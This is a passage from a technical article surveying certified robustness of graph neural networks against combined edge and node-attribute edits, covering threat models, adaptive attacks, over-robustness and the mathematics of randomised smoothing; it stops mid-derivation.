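# Certified robustness of graph neural networks when edges and node attributes change together

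## Graph neural networks, attacks on them and what a certificate promises

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input. The graph consists of nodes, the edges that link them and a list of attributes for each node. Engineers use these networks to sort scientific papers by topic, detect fraud and fake news, and classify proteins by their interactions. Outsiders can often edit both the edges and the attributes. For example, a spammer who wants a fake account to pass as genuine can add edges by making new friends and alter attributes by rewriting the profile. A robustness certificate is a proof that no set of edits within a stated limit changes a given prediction. A joint certificate covers simultaneous edits to edges and attributes.

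### From edges and attributes to a prediction

A graph neural network takes two matrices as input. For a graph with n nodes, the adjacency matrix A has n rows and n columns, with a 1 where two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. The attribute matrix F has one row per node and one column per attribute. In Cora, a citation network used in most experiments in this field, each node is a paper, each edge is a citation, and each attribute records whether a certain word occurs in the paper, so F also consists of zeros and ones. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of Cora with 2,708 papers, 5,069 edges and 1,432 attributes, in which about one in 700 entries of A is a 1.

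Most graph neural networks compute by message passing. Each node starts with its own row of F. In one round, the network mixes each node's vector with the vectors of its neighbours, multiplies the result by a matrix of learned weights and applies a simple nonlinear function. For the graph convolutional network (GCN), the standard architecture, one round is

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\hat{A}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right), \qquad H^{(0)} = F, \qquad \hat{A} = D^{-1/2}(A+I)\,D^{-1/2}.$$

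Here H holds the current vectors of all nodes, and W holds the learned weights. In the hidden layers, the function σ replaces negative numbers with zero. The identity matrix I links every node to itself, so each node keeps some of its own information. The diagonal matrix D holds the number of links of each node, and dividing by the square roots of these counts keeps a node with hundreds of neighbours from having too much influence on the others. After the last round, a final function turns each node's vector into class probabilities.

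Information travels one edge per round, so after k rounds a node's prediction depends only on the nodes within k edges of it and the edges attached to them. This region is the node's receptive field. *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) therefore discards the rest of the graph before certifying a node, which shrinks both the network and the set of edits to consider.

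In node classification, the network usually receives one large graph in which the classes of a few nodes are known, and it predicts the classes of the others. Graph classification assigns a single class to a whole graph, such as a molecule. The network pools the vectors of all the nodes, so every edge and attribute can affect the predicted class.

### One edit, many predictions

In a small example, seven nodes numbered 1 to 7 form a row, each linked to the next. Each node has one attribute, which is 1 if a certain word occurs and 0 if it does not, and all seven start at 0. The network is simplified to plain averaging, so in each round a node's new value is the mean of its own and its neighbours' values. After two rounds, the model labels a node "spam" if its value exceeds 0.15.

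Suppose an attacker inserts the word at node 4. After one round, nodes 3, 4 and 5 each have the value 1/3. After two, node 4 still has 1/3, nodes 3 and 5 have 2/9, and nodes 2 and 6 have 1/9. This one edit changes five values and flips three predictions, two of them for nodes whose attributes the attacker didn't change. Nodes 1 and 7 are three edges away, so the edit can't affect them in two rounds.

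| Edit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Word at node 4 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0 |
| New edge between 1 and 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0 |

With the word absent everywhere, every average is zero, so no change to the edges alone can flip node 1. Inserting the word at node 4 alone cannot flip it either, because node 4 is outside node 1's receptive field. A certificate for each kind of change would therefore be correct. But the two edits together do flip node 1, because the new edge brings node 4 into its receptive field, where the inserted word can affect node 1's prediction. Separate certificates for structure and attributes thus do not imply a joint certificate.

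Nodes that share edges are not independent, so an attacker can change a model's prediction for one node by editing others. Photographs in a test set, by contrast, are usually treated as independent and identically distributed samples, and editing one does not change a trained model's predictions for the rest. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, distinguished the target node from the attacker nodes, which are the ones the attacker can edit. When they edited targets directly in a Cora citation graph and retrained the GCN, the share of targets it classified correctly fell from 90% to 1%. When they could edit only five neighbours of each target, it fell to 67%. The indirect attack is much weaker, but it does not require access to the target node. Some models spread information by PageRank, a random-walk measure of how strongly nodes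 connect. For these models, Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, warned that perturbing a few edges affects the predictions for all nodes.

### Before or after training

An evasion attack edits the input of a trained model, whereas a poisoning attack edits the data before training and so also affects the learned weights. In evasion, the attacker searches for the worst graph within the budget while the weights stay fixed. Poisoning is a harder problem because each candidate graph produces its own trained weights, so the attacker has to solve one optimisation inside another. It can also do more damage. Ngo and colleagues tested Nettack, the 2018 attack of Zügner and his co-authors, with a single edit against undefended models, and measured an average misclassification rate of 27.76% when the edit came after training and 32.48% when it came before.

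Evasion and poisoning are harder to separate in the transductive setting, the usual one for node classification, because the test nodes are already in the graph during training, with their edges and attributes, and only their labels are missing. Reported robustness to evasion can therefore be misleading. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) proved that a defender can achieve perfect robustness without losing accuracy by memorising the clean graph and returning the predictions for it, ignoring any later edits. Later work has moved towards the inductive setting, where the test nodes are not available during training. *AuditVotes* (2025), for example, keeps both validation and test nodes out of the training graph.

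Dependence between nodes can also affect prediction sets, which are lists of labels that contain the true one with a chosen probability. The method in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) sets its threshold for these sets on held-out calibration nodes. In the inductive setting, edited test nodes can disturb those calibration nodes through message passing, and the paper leaves that case open.

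### Why there is no small step

An attacker can make a model misclassify a photograph by shifting thousands of pixels, each by an amount too small for the eye to notice. The attacker chooses the direction of each shift using the gradient, which measures how fast the model's error changes as each pixel changes. In a graph, an edge is either present or absent, and so is a word in a node's attributes. Zügner and Günnemann noted that work on ordinary neural networks often limits the change to less than 0.1, but any limit below 1 rules out every edit to a binary attribute. Attack budgets for graphs therefore limit the number of edits.

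Nobody can check a large graph by eye, so "unnoticeable" also needs another meaning here. Zügner and colleagues defined it statistically in their 2018 attack. They accepted an edge edit only if the distribution of the number of links per node stayed close to the original, and they added a word to a paper only if it tended to occur alongside words already there.

An attacker can still compute a gradient by treating an entry of A as if it could take any value between 0 and 1. But the gradient describes the effect of an infinitesimal change, while a real edit switches the entry from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. When Zügner and colleagues plotted gradients against the true change in loss, the two often disagreed, sometimes in sign. This weakens gradient attacks more on some graphs than on others. On the Cora graph, a simple gradient attack left 3% of targets correctly classified, compared with 1% for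 Nettack. On a network of political blogs, the figures were 41% and 6%.

Edits also interact. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) showed that two edge flips that each lower the loss on their own can raise it when made together, which a gradient taken one edge at a time cannot reveal. Its attack works without gradients. It keeps a population of candidate edit lists, scores each by the model's accuracy after the edits, combines parts of the best ones and adds random changes. It also discards edits outside the receptive field of the nodes under attack, which would waste budget. On average, this search cut accuracy by about 11% more than the best earlier attack, so gradient-based tests had evidently missed much of the possible damage.

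The same discreteness hampers the defender, who cannot check every combination of edits. Cora, as described above, has about 3.7 million possible edges and 3.9 million entries in F. An attacker allowed one edge edit and one word edit therefore has some 14 trillion combinations, including those with edits outside the target node's receptive field.

### Attacks on both inputs

Nettack can edit both edges and node attributes. When Zügner and colleagues compared these edits on a simplified model, changing edges did more harm than changing attributes. Changing both did the most harm, and only around three changes were needed to cause a misclassification.

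Recent experiments mostly use graphs whose nodes carry full text, which a language model converts into attributes. In *GRAPHTEXTACK*, Ma, Trivedi and Koutra (2025) injected new nodes before training without changing the existing graph, and chose the new nodes' edges and text-derived attributes together. On Cora, accuracy fell from 80.95% to 62.02% at the largest injection budget they tried. The best text-only attack, which rewrote the text of every node, lowered it to 74.36%. It is less clear how much of the drop comes from choosing edges and attributes together, because a version of Nettack adapted to inject nodes came within 0.6 points of the joint attack, and a rival injection attack did slightly better on another dataset, WikiCS.

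Ma, Wang and Yan (2026) make a cleaner comparison in *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*. They took graphs that a structural attack had already poisoned and then altered the text as well. In most cases accuracy dropped further, by as much as 7.6 points on PubMed, a citation network of medical papers, but in a few it rose, once by 1.5 points. They ran the two attacks separately and did not search for edits that reinforce each other, so these figures probably understate the damage a coordinated attacker could do.

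There is also a theoretical reason to treat edges and attributes together. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) derives the best attribute attack for a relaxed version of the attacker's problem. The solution splits into a factor that depends only on the learned weights and gives the direction of the change, and a factor that depends only on the graph and spreads the change over the nodes in proportion to their number of neighbours. The harm an attribute edit can do therefore depends on the edges, which a joint attacker can also edit.

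### Defences that held until someone attacked them

Researchers responded to the first attacks with dozens of defences. Some delete suspicious edges, some change how a node combines its neighbours' vectors, and some alter training. Researchers usually tested a defence by attacking an ordinary GCN and feeding the resulting graph to the defended model. An adaptive attack instead takes the defence into account from the start.

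Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, categorised 49 published defences, chose seven that spanned the main strategies before running any experiments, and built an adaptive attack for each. Measured robustness fell by 40% on average, and almost half of the seven did worse than an undefended GCN. SVD-GCN, one of the seven, replaces A with a simplified approximation that filters out the edges typical of Nettack. The adaptive attack estimates how well each possible edge would survive this filter and edits those likely to survive. On a Cora graph, edits amounting to 2% of the edges pushed accuracy below 24%. Producing the first working attack on SVD-GCN took about three days, compared with half an hour for a defence that deletes edges between dissimilar nodes. The attacks edited edges, and only one of the seven defence papers discussed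 attribute edits.

The benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, which ran more than 453,000 experiments, still left out attacks tailored to a defence's core mechanism. On Cora, a single edit by the stronger attacks, made after training, flipped an undefended GCN's predictions for roughly 26% to 32% of the chosen targets. The targets deliberately included nodes with few neighbours and nodes near the decision boundary, so this is not a rate for the whole graph. The best defence on the citation graphs, GNNGuard, which filters out links between dissimilar nodes, cut the average rate to about 5%. That figure applies to an attacker who does not know what the defence is, and GNNGuard was among the seven defences that Mujkanovic and colleagues had already weakened. On Chameleon, a graph in which linked nodes often differ in class, GNNGuard deleted every edge, and the attack success rate was zero.

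### What a certificate guarantees

A failed attack shows only that one attacker failed. A certificate concerns all attackers within the budget. Write f(A, F) for the model's prediction and B(A, F) for the set of all inputs that the permitted edits can produce from A and F. The certificate then establishes that

$$f(A', F') = f(A, F) \quad \text{for every } (A', F') \in B(A, F).$$

In *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020) called certificates unbreakable by definition, unlike heuristic defences, which a better attack may always defeat. The guarantee holds only within B, and some methods, including theirs, prove it only up to a small, stated probability of error. It also depends on when the attack happens. According to *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025), most certified defences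 for graph neural networks address evasion, where the attack comes after training, and few address poisoning, where it comes before.

Attacks give an upper bound on robustness, because each successful attack finds a harmful edit, and certificates typically give a lower bound. A node without a certificate may still be robust if no attack has succeeded against it.

A certificate guarantees that a prediction will stay the same under any change within a given budget, but the prediction may still be wrong. A model that assigns every paper to the same topic, for example, has a certificate for every node at any budget. It therefore matters which of two summary figures a study reports. The certified ratio is the share of test nodes or graphs whose prediction is certified at a given budget, right or wrong. Certified accuracy is the share whose prediction is both certified and correct. If a model classifies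 80 of 100 test nodes correctly and 70 nodes have certificates, 62 of them correctly classified, then the certified ratio is 70% and the certified accuracy is 62%. The constant model has a certified ratio of 100%, but its certified accuracy is only the share of papers that belong to its one topic.

Both figures also depend on the graph the defender starts from. Akhondzadeh and colleagues used their evolutionary search to attack the certified ratio, looking for edge edits that leave fewer nodes with a certificate. The proofs still hold after such an attack, because a certificate covers inputs close to the one it was computed for. If an attacker has already edited that input, the certificate guarantees that a prediction on the edited graph is stable.

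In 2019 Zügner and Günnemann published the first certificates for graph neural networks, which covered edits to attributes. The same year Bojchevski and Günnemann did the same for edits to structure and named joint edits as future work. In 2020 Bojchevski and colleagues published the first certificate for both kinds of edit. It works for any graph neural network, and for whole graphs as well as single nodes.

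## Stating which edits the attacker may make

A certificate holds for every input in the set B(A, F), so the first step is to define that set. A threat model describes what an attacker can do. For graphs, it lists the entries of A and F that the attacker may change and limits the number of changes.

### Counting entries

The L0 distance between two matrices of the same shape is the number of entries in which they differ, whatever the size of each difference. For example, inserting three words into a paper's abstract changes F by an L0 distance of 3.

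L-infinity and L2 distance, both common in work on images, suit binary data less well. L-infinity distance, the largest single difference, equals 1 after any edit to a binary matrix, so a limit of 1 lets the attacker change every entry. L2 distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences, equals √k after k edits. An L2 limit of 2 permits the same edits as an L0 limit of 4, but the L0 limit gives the number of edits directly.

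A single limit treats all edits alike, although additions and deletions offer the attacker very different opportunities. After cleaning, the Cora-ML citation graph that Bojchevski and colleagues used has 2,810 papers, 7,981 edges and 2,879 attributes. Unlinked pairs of papers outnumber linked pairs by almost 500 to 1, and zeros in F outnumber ones by about 56 to 1. Their joint certificate therefore has four radii, one each for edges added, edges deleted, attribute bits added and attribute bits deleted:

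$$
B(A,F)=\left\{(A',F') :
\begin{array}{ll}
\#\{i<j : A_{ij}=0,\ A'_{ij}=1\}\le r_a^{A}, & \#\{i<j : A_{ij}=1,\ A'_{ij}=0\}\le r_d^{A},\\
\#\{i,k : F_{ik}=0,\ F'_{ik}=1\}\le r_a^{F}, & \#\{i,k : F_{ik}=1,\ F'_{ik}=0\}\le r_d^{F}
\end{array}\right\}
$$

The symbol # stands for "the number of", and the condition i < j means each undirected edge is counted once. Setting a radius to zero rules out the kind of edit it limits.

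Certificates with separate radii for additions and deletions can also be combined to cover an ordinary L0 limit, which caps only the total number of edits. If the attacker may make any three edge edits, these can be three additions, two additions and one deletion, one addition and two deletions, or three deletions. A prediction certified for all four splits is safe against any three edits, and smaller attacks need no extra check because the larger sets include them. When r edits can fall on both the edge and attribute matrices, there are (r+1)(r+2)(r+3)/6 splits, or 20 for three edits and 286 for ten.

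The number of inputs in the set grows steeply with the radii. Cora-ML has 3.9 million pairs of papers and 8.1 million attribute bits, so there are about 3.2 × 10¹³ ways to combine one edge edit with one attribute edit. A computer that tested a billion combinations per second would need about nine hours to check a single prediction, or about eight billion years if the attacker could make two edits of each kind. Restricting the search to the target's receptive field is of limited help, because an added edge can bring distant nodes into it. Certification methods instead bound the worst case over the whole set at once.

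### Why separate guarantees do not combine

Suppose a classifier adds up the scores of a node and its neighbours and predicts the positive class if the sum is at least 0. The target has two neighbours, and all three nodes have a score of +1, so the sum is 3. The attacker can link the target to nodes with a score of −1, and each new link lowers the sum by 1. The attacker can also flip the score of the target or a neighbour from +1 to −1, and each flip lowers the sum by 2.

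| Scores flipped | No added neighbours | 1 added | 2 added | 3 added | 4 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| 2 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 | −5 |

The prediction survives three added neighbours if the scores stay fixed, and one flipped score if the edges stay fixed. Two added neighbours plus one flip are enough to change it, because they bring the sum down to −1. Both kinds of edit reduce the same margin of 3, by 1 for each addition and 2 for each flip, so the prediction survives a additions and f flips exactly when a + 2f ≤ 3. Neither edit makes the other more harmful, unlike in the example of seven nodes in a row, where the new edge gave the inserted word a route to the target.

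A joint certificate thus describes a region of budgets. In this example, the largest safe budgets are three additions with no flip and one addition with one flip. In *Collective Robustness Certificates*, Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023) store such a region by listing the smallest budgets outside it, which here are four additions, two additions with one flip, and two flips. A budget is outside the region exactly when it is at least as large as one of these in every coordinate. This list is enough because a certificate for a large budget also holds for every smaller one. With all four radii the region has four dimensions, so a chart of the two edge radii with both attribute radii at zero shows no joint guarantee.

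### Where the edits may fall

The four radii are global budgets, which limit the total number of edits but let the attacker make them anywhere. A local budget limits the edits at each node. Zügner and Günnemann used both for attributes, with at most Q changes overall and at most q at any one node. Bojchevski and Günnemann used both for edges. They also divided the possible edges into fixed ones, which the attacker cannot change, and "fragile" ones, which the attacker can add or delete. The attacker can only delete edges if the fragile edges are exactly the existing ones, and can only add edges if every existing edge is fixed.

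For the same total number of edits, a certificate with only a global budget gives a stronger guarantee than one that also limits edits per node, because it also covers attacks that concentrate every edit on one node. This standard can be very demanding. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, point out that a budget of 5% of the edges in Cora amounts to 263 edits. An attacker could apply all of them to one paper, although most papers have only a few links.

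The choice also affects how hard the certificate is to compute. Bojchevski and Günnemann studied PageRank-based models and could find the worst graph exactly and efficiently when there were only local budgets. Adding a global budget made the problem NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. They instead computed a lower bound on the worst case, which still gives a valid certificate.

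Schuchardt and colleagues limit the attacker with four global radii, four local radii for each node and a cap on the number of nodes the attacker controls. The attacker chooses these nodes, can change attributes only at them, and can edit an edge only if it touches at least one of them. For example, the spammer with fake accounts could be limited to controlling at most two accounts after training. The spammer could then add at most ten friendships, each involving at least one of those accounts, and delete none. In each controlled account's profile, at most twenty attributes could change from 0 to 1, and none from 1 to 0.

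### What counts as one edit

In an undirected graph, a new edge changes two entries of A, one for each direction. Bojchevski and colleagues count this as one edit, while Bojchevski and Günnemann count each direction separately. When Bojchevski and colleagues compared the two certificates in 2020, they noted that their own effective radius was double the plotted one. Doubling is only a rough conversion, because an attacker allowed directed edits can also add an edge in one direction without adding its reverse.

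Attribute changes can be counted by bit or by node. Someone who rewrites a Cora-ML abstract could change any of its 2,879 bits, whereas Bojchevski and colleagues reported that the radii they could certify in practice were typically below 100. If the attacker controls a node's whole account, it makes more sense to allow arbitrary changes in up to r rows of the attribute matrix F. But a node limit does not replace a bit limit, because a limit of three nodes excludes an attack that changes one word at each of four.

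Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing*, limit both the number of nodes and the size of the change:

$$\#\{i : F'_i \ne F_i\}\le r \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lVert F'-F\rVert_p\le \epsilon.$$

Here F_i is the row for node i, and the second condition limits the total change across all rows, measured by a chosen distance such as L2. This fits an attacker who controls a few accounts in a large social network but may change those accounts a lot. The implementation covers only attributes, although the framework could in principle include edges. Certificates of this kind rely on noise applied to whole nodes.

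The attacker may also add nodes, as spammers do when they open new accounts. Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Node-aware Bi-smoothing*, allow at most ρ new nodes, each with arbitrary attributes and at most τ edges. They consider this more realistic than editing existing nodes, because the attacker needs to control only the new ones. They also cite an attack that doubled the misclassification rate with one new node and one edge.

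A graph with extra nodes has a larger adjacency matrix, so its L0 distance from the original is undefined. Lai and colleagues avoid this by adding ρ isolated nodes to the clean graph beforehand. These do not affect any other prediction in a message-passing network, and the attack then becomes the addition of at most ρτ edges. The attributes of the new nodes do not count towards the attribute budget. The conversion is valid but requires a large addition radius, which is 50 for ten new nodes with five edges each. When Lai and colleagues tried it with the 2020 method, certified accuracy at that budget was zero.

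### Giving edits different costs

L0 distance depends on how the nodes are numbered. For example, the chain 1–2–3 has edges 1–2 and 2–3. Swapping the numbers 1 and 2 gives the chain 2–1–3, which has edges 1–2 and 1–3. The adjacency matrices differ by one deletion and one addition, although the graph is the same. Graph edit distance does not depend on the numbering, because it is the smallest number of edits that turns one graph into a renumbered copy of the other.

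Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, extend this distance to attributes and give each kind of edit its own cost. If n with the matching labels is the number of edits of each kind, the total cost is

$$c_a^{A}n_a^{A}+c_d^{A}n_d^{A}+c_a^{F}n_a^{F}+c_d^{F}n_d^{F},$$

and the distance is the lowest total over all renumberings. An infinite cost forbids that kind of edit. In a social network, for instance, a defender might make deletions expensive because the attacker would have to persuade two strangers to end their friendship.

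Checking whether the edit distance between two graphs is below a limit is NP-hard, but a certificate does not require this check. In a message-passing network, each node keeps its prediction when the nodes are renumbered. Schuchardt and colleagues proved that an ordinary certificate for such a network therefore also covers every renumbered copy of the graphs in its set. This remains true for certificates based on random edits, as long as the noise is applied in the same way to all nodes.

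Four-radius certificates can handle weighted edits in the same way as a plain L0 limit. Suppose adding an edge has weight 2, deleting one has weight 1, and the attacker's edits can have a total weight of at most 4. The defender then needs certificates for two additions, one addition with two deletions, and four deletions.

On Cora-ML, Schuchardt and colleagues found that counting each edge addition more heavily toward the attacker's budget significantly increased certified accuracy at the same total budget, while counting deletions more heavily made almost no difference. They took this as a sign that additions are much better at changing predictions. The experiment used noise that deleted edges far more often than it added them, which by itself makes deletions easier to certify. But when they certified attributes with a method that uses no noise, the weight on additions again mattered more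 than the weight on deletions.

### Attributes that are not zeros and ones

Some attributes, such as account type, take one of several values. Bojchevski and colleagues therefore add a third radius that counts changes from one nonzero value to another, which are neither additions nor deletions.

Counting works less well for continuous attributes, because L0 distance treats a rounding error and a thousandfold increase as one edit each. It is also a poor fit for text that a language model has converted into a list of numbers, since replacing one word can shift most of the list. Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, count edge edits but give every attribute of every node an interval:

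$$\epsilon^{l}_{v,i}\le F'_{v,i}\le \epsilon^{u}_{v,i}.$$

A set of fragile pairs, a global budget and a local budget for each node limit the attacker's edge edits. The attacker can edit edges within these limits and change attributes at the same time, so this is also a joint threat model. Any number of attributes can change, and all of them can shift to the ends of their intervals at once. That suits measurement error, or an attacker who can change many values slightly. To cover an attacker who completely changes a few unknown entries, the defender would have to widen every interval, which would also let the attacker completely change all the entries. The combined limit from Scholten and colleagues is closer to that situation because it restricts both the number of nodes and the total change.

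### Edits that change the right answer

The same number of edits can have very different effects. In the example with scores, two flipped scores change the prediction but two added neighbours do not. Weighting edits by type can correct for this only on average, since the effect of an edit also depends on where it is made. For example, one false link can affect the prediction for a paper with two citations far more than for a paper with two hundred.

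Gosch and colleagues raise a more serious objection, that an edit within the budget may change the node's true class. The prediction should then change, but a certificate guarantees that it will not. To measure how often this happens, they generated artificial graphs from known probabilities, which let them compute a node's most likely class before and after an attack. Each graph had 1,000 nodes in two classes. Nodes of the same class were about four times as likely to be linked as nodes of different classes, and each node had about four links, in line with Cora.

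They linked each target to nodes of the other class and recorded how often its most likely class changed. The parameter K sets how far apart the two classes' attributes are. The first row of the table gives the best possible accuracy from attributes alone, and the other rows give the share of targets whose most likely class changed.

| | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy from attributes alone | 68.4% | 92.6% | 99.3% |
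| 1 added edge | 9.1% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 2 added edges | 25.7% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| 3 added edges | 46.8% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| 4 added edges | 66.6% | 25.7% | 3.4% |
| Two more edges than the target had | 99.4% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

At K = 1, a model whose predictions all survive three edge edits would be wrong on almost half of these edited graphs. Gosch and colleagues call this over-robustness. A larger radius is therefore not always better, especially for nodes with few links and uninformative attributes. Checks for suspicious edits do not solve the problem. Nettack preserves the distribution of links per node, but Gosch and colleagues note that repeatedly swapping the ends of two edges can completely rewire a graph without changing that distribution.

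Ordinary networks are over-robust too. At K = 0.5, with as many edits allowed as the target had links, over-robustness made up 30.3% of a GCN's measured robustness against a weak attack and 11.4% against Nettack. The evidence from real graphs is less direct, because nobody knows how the true classes would change. On Cora-ML, the median prediction for papers with a single link survived more than ten edits by the weak attack, and Gosch and colleagues conjectured that some of this was over-robustness. They edited only edges. A joint budget also lets the attacker change the true class by editing attributes, since replacing enough words in a paper on neural networks turns it into a paper on another subject.

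There is still a good case for limiting the attacker by a count of edits. A budget that allows graphs whose true class has changed also allows graphs whose true class is the same but which the model misclassifies, and a defender needs protection from those. A count is also easy to state and check, whereas a rule that excluded every change of class would require knowing the true classes, which the classifier is meant to predict. Gosch and colleagues found that under strong attacks, models ranked in the same order whether or not changes of class were taken into account, although under weak attacks the order could change considerably. Counting also makes certificates practical to compute. In the method of Bojchevski and colleagues, the bound depends only on how many edits of each kind the attacker makes, so one calculation covers every way of placing them.

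The usual practice is still to count edits. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) defines an attack as a search within a budget for the graph that most increases the model's loss. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) plots certified accuracy against the attribute addition and deletion radii for a GCN and a more robust variant on Cora. Gosch and colleagues recommend starting with such budgets and adding domain knowledge. In their artificial graphs, when edges mattered for the classification, a node's most likely class changed, on average, after no more edits than the node had links. This suggests keeping each node's local edge budget well below its number of links.

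## Computing a joint certificate with random edits

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into one with a certificate. The defender makes many randomly edited copies of the input, runs the classifier on each copy and returns the class with the most votes. An attacker's few edits change the mix of noisy copies only a little, so they cannot overturn a sufficiently one-sided vote. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) derives exactly how one-sided the vote must be for images with Gaussian noise. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) does the same for discrete data. Bojchevski and colleagues adapted the method to graphs in 2020, and in 2025 *AuditVotes* still called randomised smoothing the mainstream approach to certified robustness.

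### The smoothed classifier and its noise

Let x be the list of all zeros and ones that the attacker may edit. For a joint certificate, x contains the entries of A, with each pair of nodes counted once, followed by the entries of F. The noise φ flips each entry independently, with a probability that depends on the entry's current value:

$$
\Pr(\phi(x)_i \neq x_i)=\begin{cases} p_+ & \text{if } x_i=0,\\ p_- & \text{if } x_i=1.\end{cases}
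$$

Lee and colleagues used a single flip probability for zeros and ones, which adds too many edges to a sparse graph. Flipping 1% of the entries of A would give each Cora-ML paper about 28 random new neighbours, while the average paper has only six real ones. With separate probabilities for adding (p+) and deleting (p-), the noise can delete often and add rarely. Bojchevski and colleagues call this noise sparsity-aware. An average Cora-ML paper contains about 51 of the 2,879 words in the vocabulary. With p+ = 0.01 and p- = 0.6 for the attributes, a typical noisy copy keeps 20 of those words and gains 28 random ones.

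The base classifier f can be any graph neural network. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f gives most often on noisy copies:

$$
g(x)=\arg\max_{y}\ \Pr\big(f(\phi(x))=y\big).
$$

In node classification, one noisy copy of the graph yields a vote for every node. The certificate applies to g, so the defender must deploy g rather than f. Computing the certificate requires only the outputs of f on the noisy copies, not an analysis of how messages pass through the network.

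### The worst classifier that fits the votes

Suppose f assigns class y to a share p of the noisy copies of the clean input x. The attacker then replaces x with an edited input x', and the defender needs to know how far the share can fall. Following f through every possible x' is out of the question. Lee and colleagues therefore considered every classifier h that would have produced the same share on x, and took the lowest share that any of them could have on x':

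$$
\rho(p)=\min_{h:\ \Pr(h(\phi(x))=y)=p}\ \Pr\big(h(\phi(x'))=y\big).
$$

Since f is one of these classifiers, it predicts y on at least a share ρ(p) of the noisy copies of x'. If ρ(p) exceeds 1/2, class y still has a majority and g(x') = y.

The minimum looks hard to find, but a simple rule solves it. Each possible noisy outcome z has one probability of arising from x and another of arising from x'. The classifier h must assign y to outcomes whose total probability under x is p. The worst h uses outcomes that are common under x and rare under x'. To construct it, rank the outcomes by the likelihood ratio

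$$
\eta(z)=\frac{\Pr(\phi(x)=z)}{\Pr(\phi(x')=z)}
$$

and assign y from the top down until the total under x reaches p, splitting the last group if necessary. Statisticians know this rule as the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which describes the best test for deciding between two hypotheses. Here the hypotheses are that the noisy copy came from x and that it came from x'.

The bound is tight, meaning a defender who knows only p cannot prove a stronger one, because the worst h would have produced the same votes. But a trained network is unlikely to resemble the worst h, so a node that fails the test may still be robust. Bojchevski and colleagues listed this as a limitation. Their bound does not account for any smoothness in f or for the tendency of neighbouring nodes to receive the same prediction.

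### Regions of constant likelihood ratio

Cora-ML has about 12 million entries that an attacker could edit, so there are far too many noisy outcomes to rank one by one. But the outcomes fall into a few groups, and those within each group have the same likelihood ratio.

Suppose x' differs from x by r_a additions and r_d deletions. The two inputs agree in every other entry, so the noise has the same distribution there and those entries cancel in η. Each edited entry contributes one factor to η, whose value depends on whether the entry's noisy value matches the clean input or the edited one.

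| Attacker's edit | Factor if the noisy value matches x | Factor if it matches x' |
|---|---|---|
| Addition (0 to 1) | (1 − p+) / p- | p+ / (1 − p-) |
| Deletion (1 to 0) | (1 − p-) / p+ | p- / (1 − p+) |

Moving from the middle column to the right-hand column multiplies η by the same number in both rows:

$$
\kappa=\frac{p_+\,p_-}{(1-p_+)(1-p_-)}.
$$

The ratio therefore depends only on how many of the edited entries have a noisy value different from the clean one, and not on which entries they are. Call this number q. It runs from 0 to r_a + r_d, which gives r_a + r_d + 1 regions, and the ratio in region q is

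$$
\eta_q=\kappa^{\,q}\left(\frac{1-p_+}{p_-}\right)^{r_a}\left(\frac{1-p_-}{p_+}\right)^{r_d}.
$$

If p+ and p- add up to less than 1, κ is below 1 and the ratio falls as q rises, so the regions are already in the right order. If the sum is more than 1, the order reverses. If it is exactly 1, every entry of a noisy copy is a one with probability p+, whatever its original value. The certificate then covers every possible edit, but the noisy copies contain no information about the input, so the classifier is useless.

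The greedy rule also needs the probability of each region. Starting from x, the noise flips each of the r_a added entries with probability p+ and each of the r_d deleted entries with probability p-. The number of flips follows a Poisson-binomial distribution, which counts successes in independent trials with unequal chances:

$$
\pi_q=\sum_{i}\binom{r_a}{i}p_+^{\,i}(1-p_+)^{r_a-i}\binom{r_d}{q-i}p_-^{\,q-i}(1-p_-)^{r_d-q+i}.
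$$

The sum runs over the possible numbers i of flips among the added entries. Bojchevski and colleagues compute the same quantity without binomial coefficients, using the recursion

$$
R(q)=\frac1q\sum_{i=1}^{q}(-1)^{i+1}\,T(i)\,R(q-i),\qquad T(i)=r_a\left(\frac{p_+}{1-p_+}\right)^{i}+r_d\left(\frac{p_-}{1-p_-}\right)^{i},
$$

which starts from R(0) = 1. Multiplying R(q) by (1 − p+)^r_a (1 − p-)^r_d then gives π_q. The alternating signs can magnify rounding errors, and the published code uses high-precision arithmetic.

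Dividing π_q by η_q gives π'_q, the probability that a noisy copy of x' lands in the same region. Let H be the first region at which the running total of π reaches p. Then

$$
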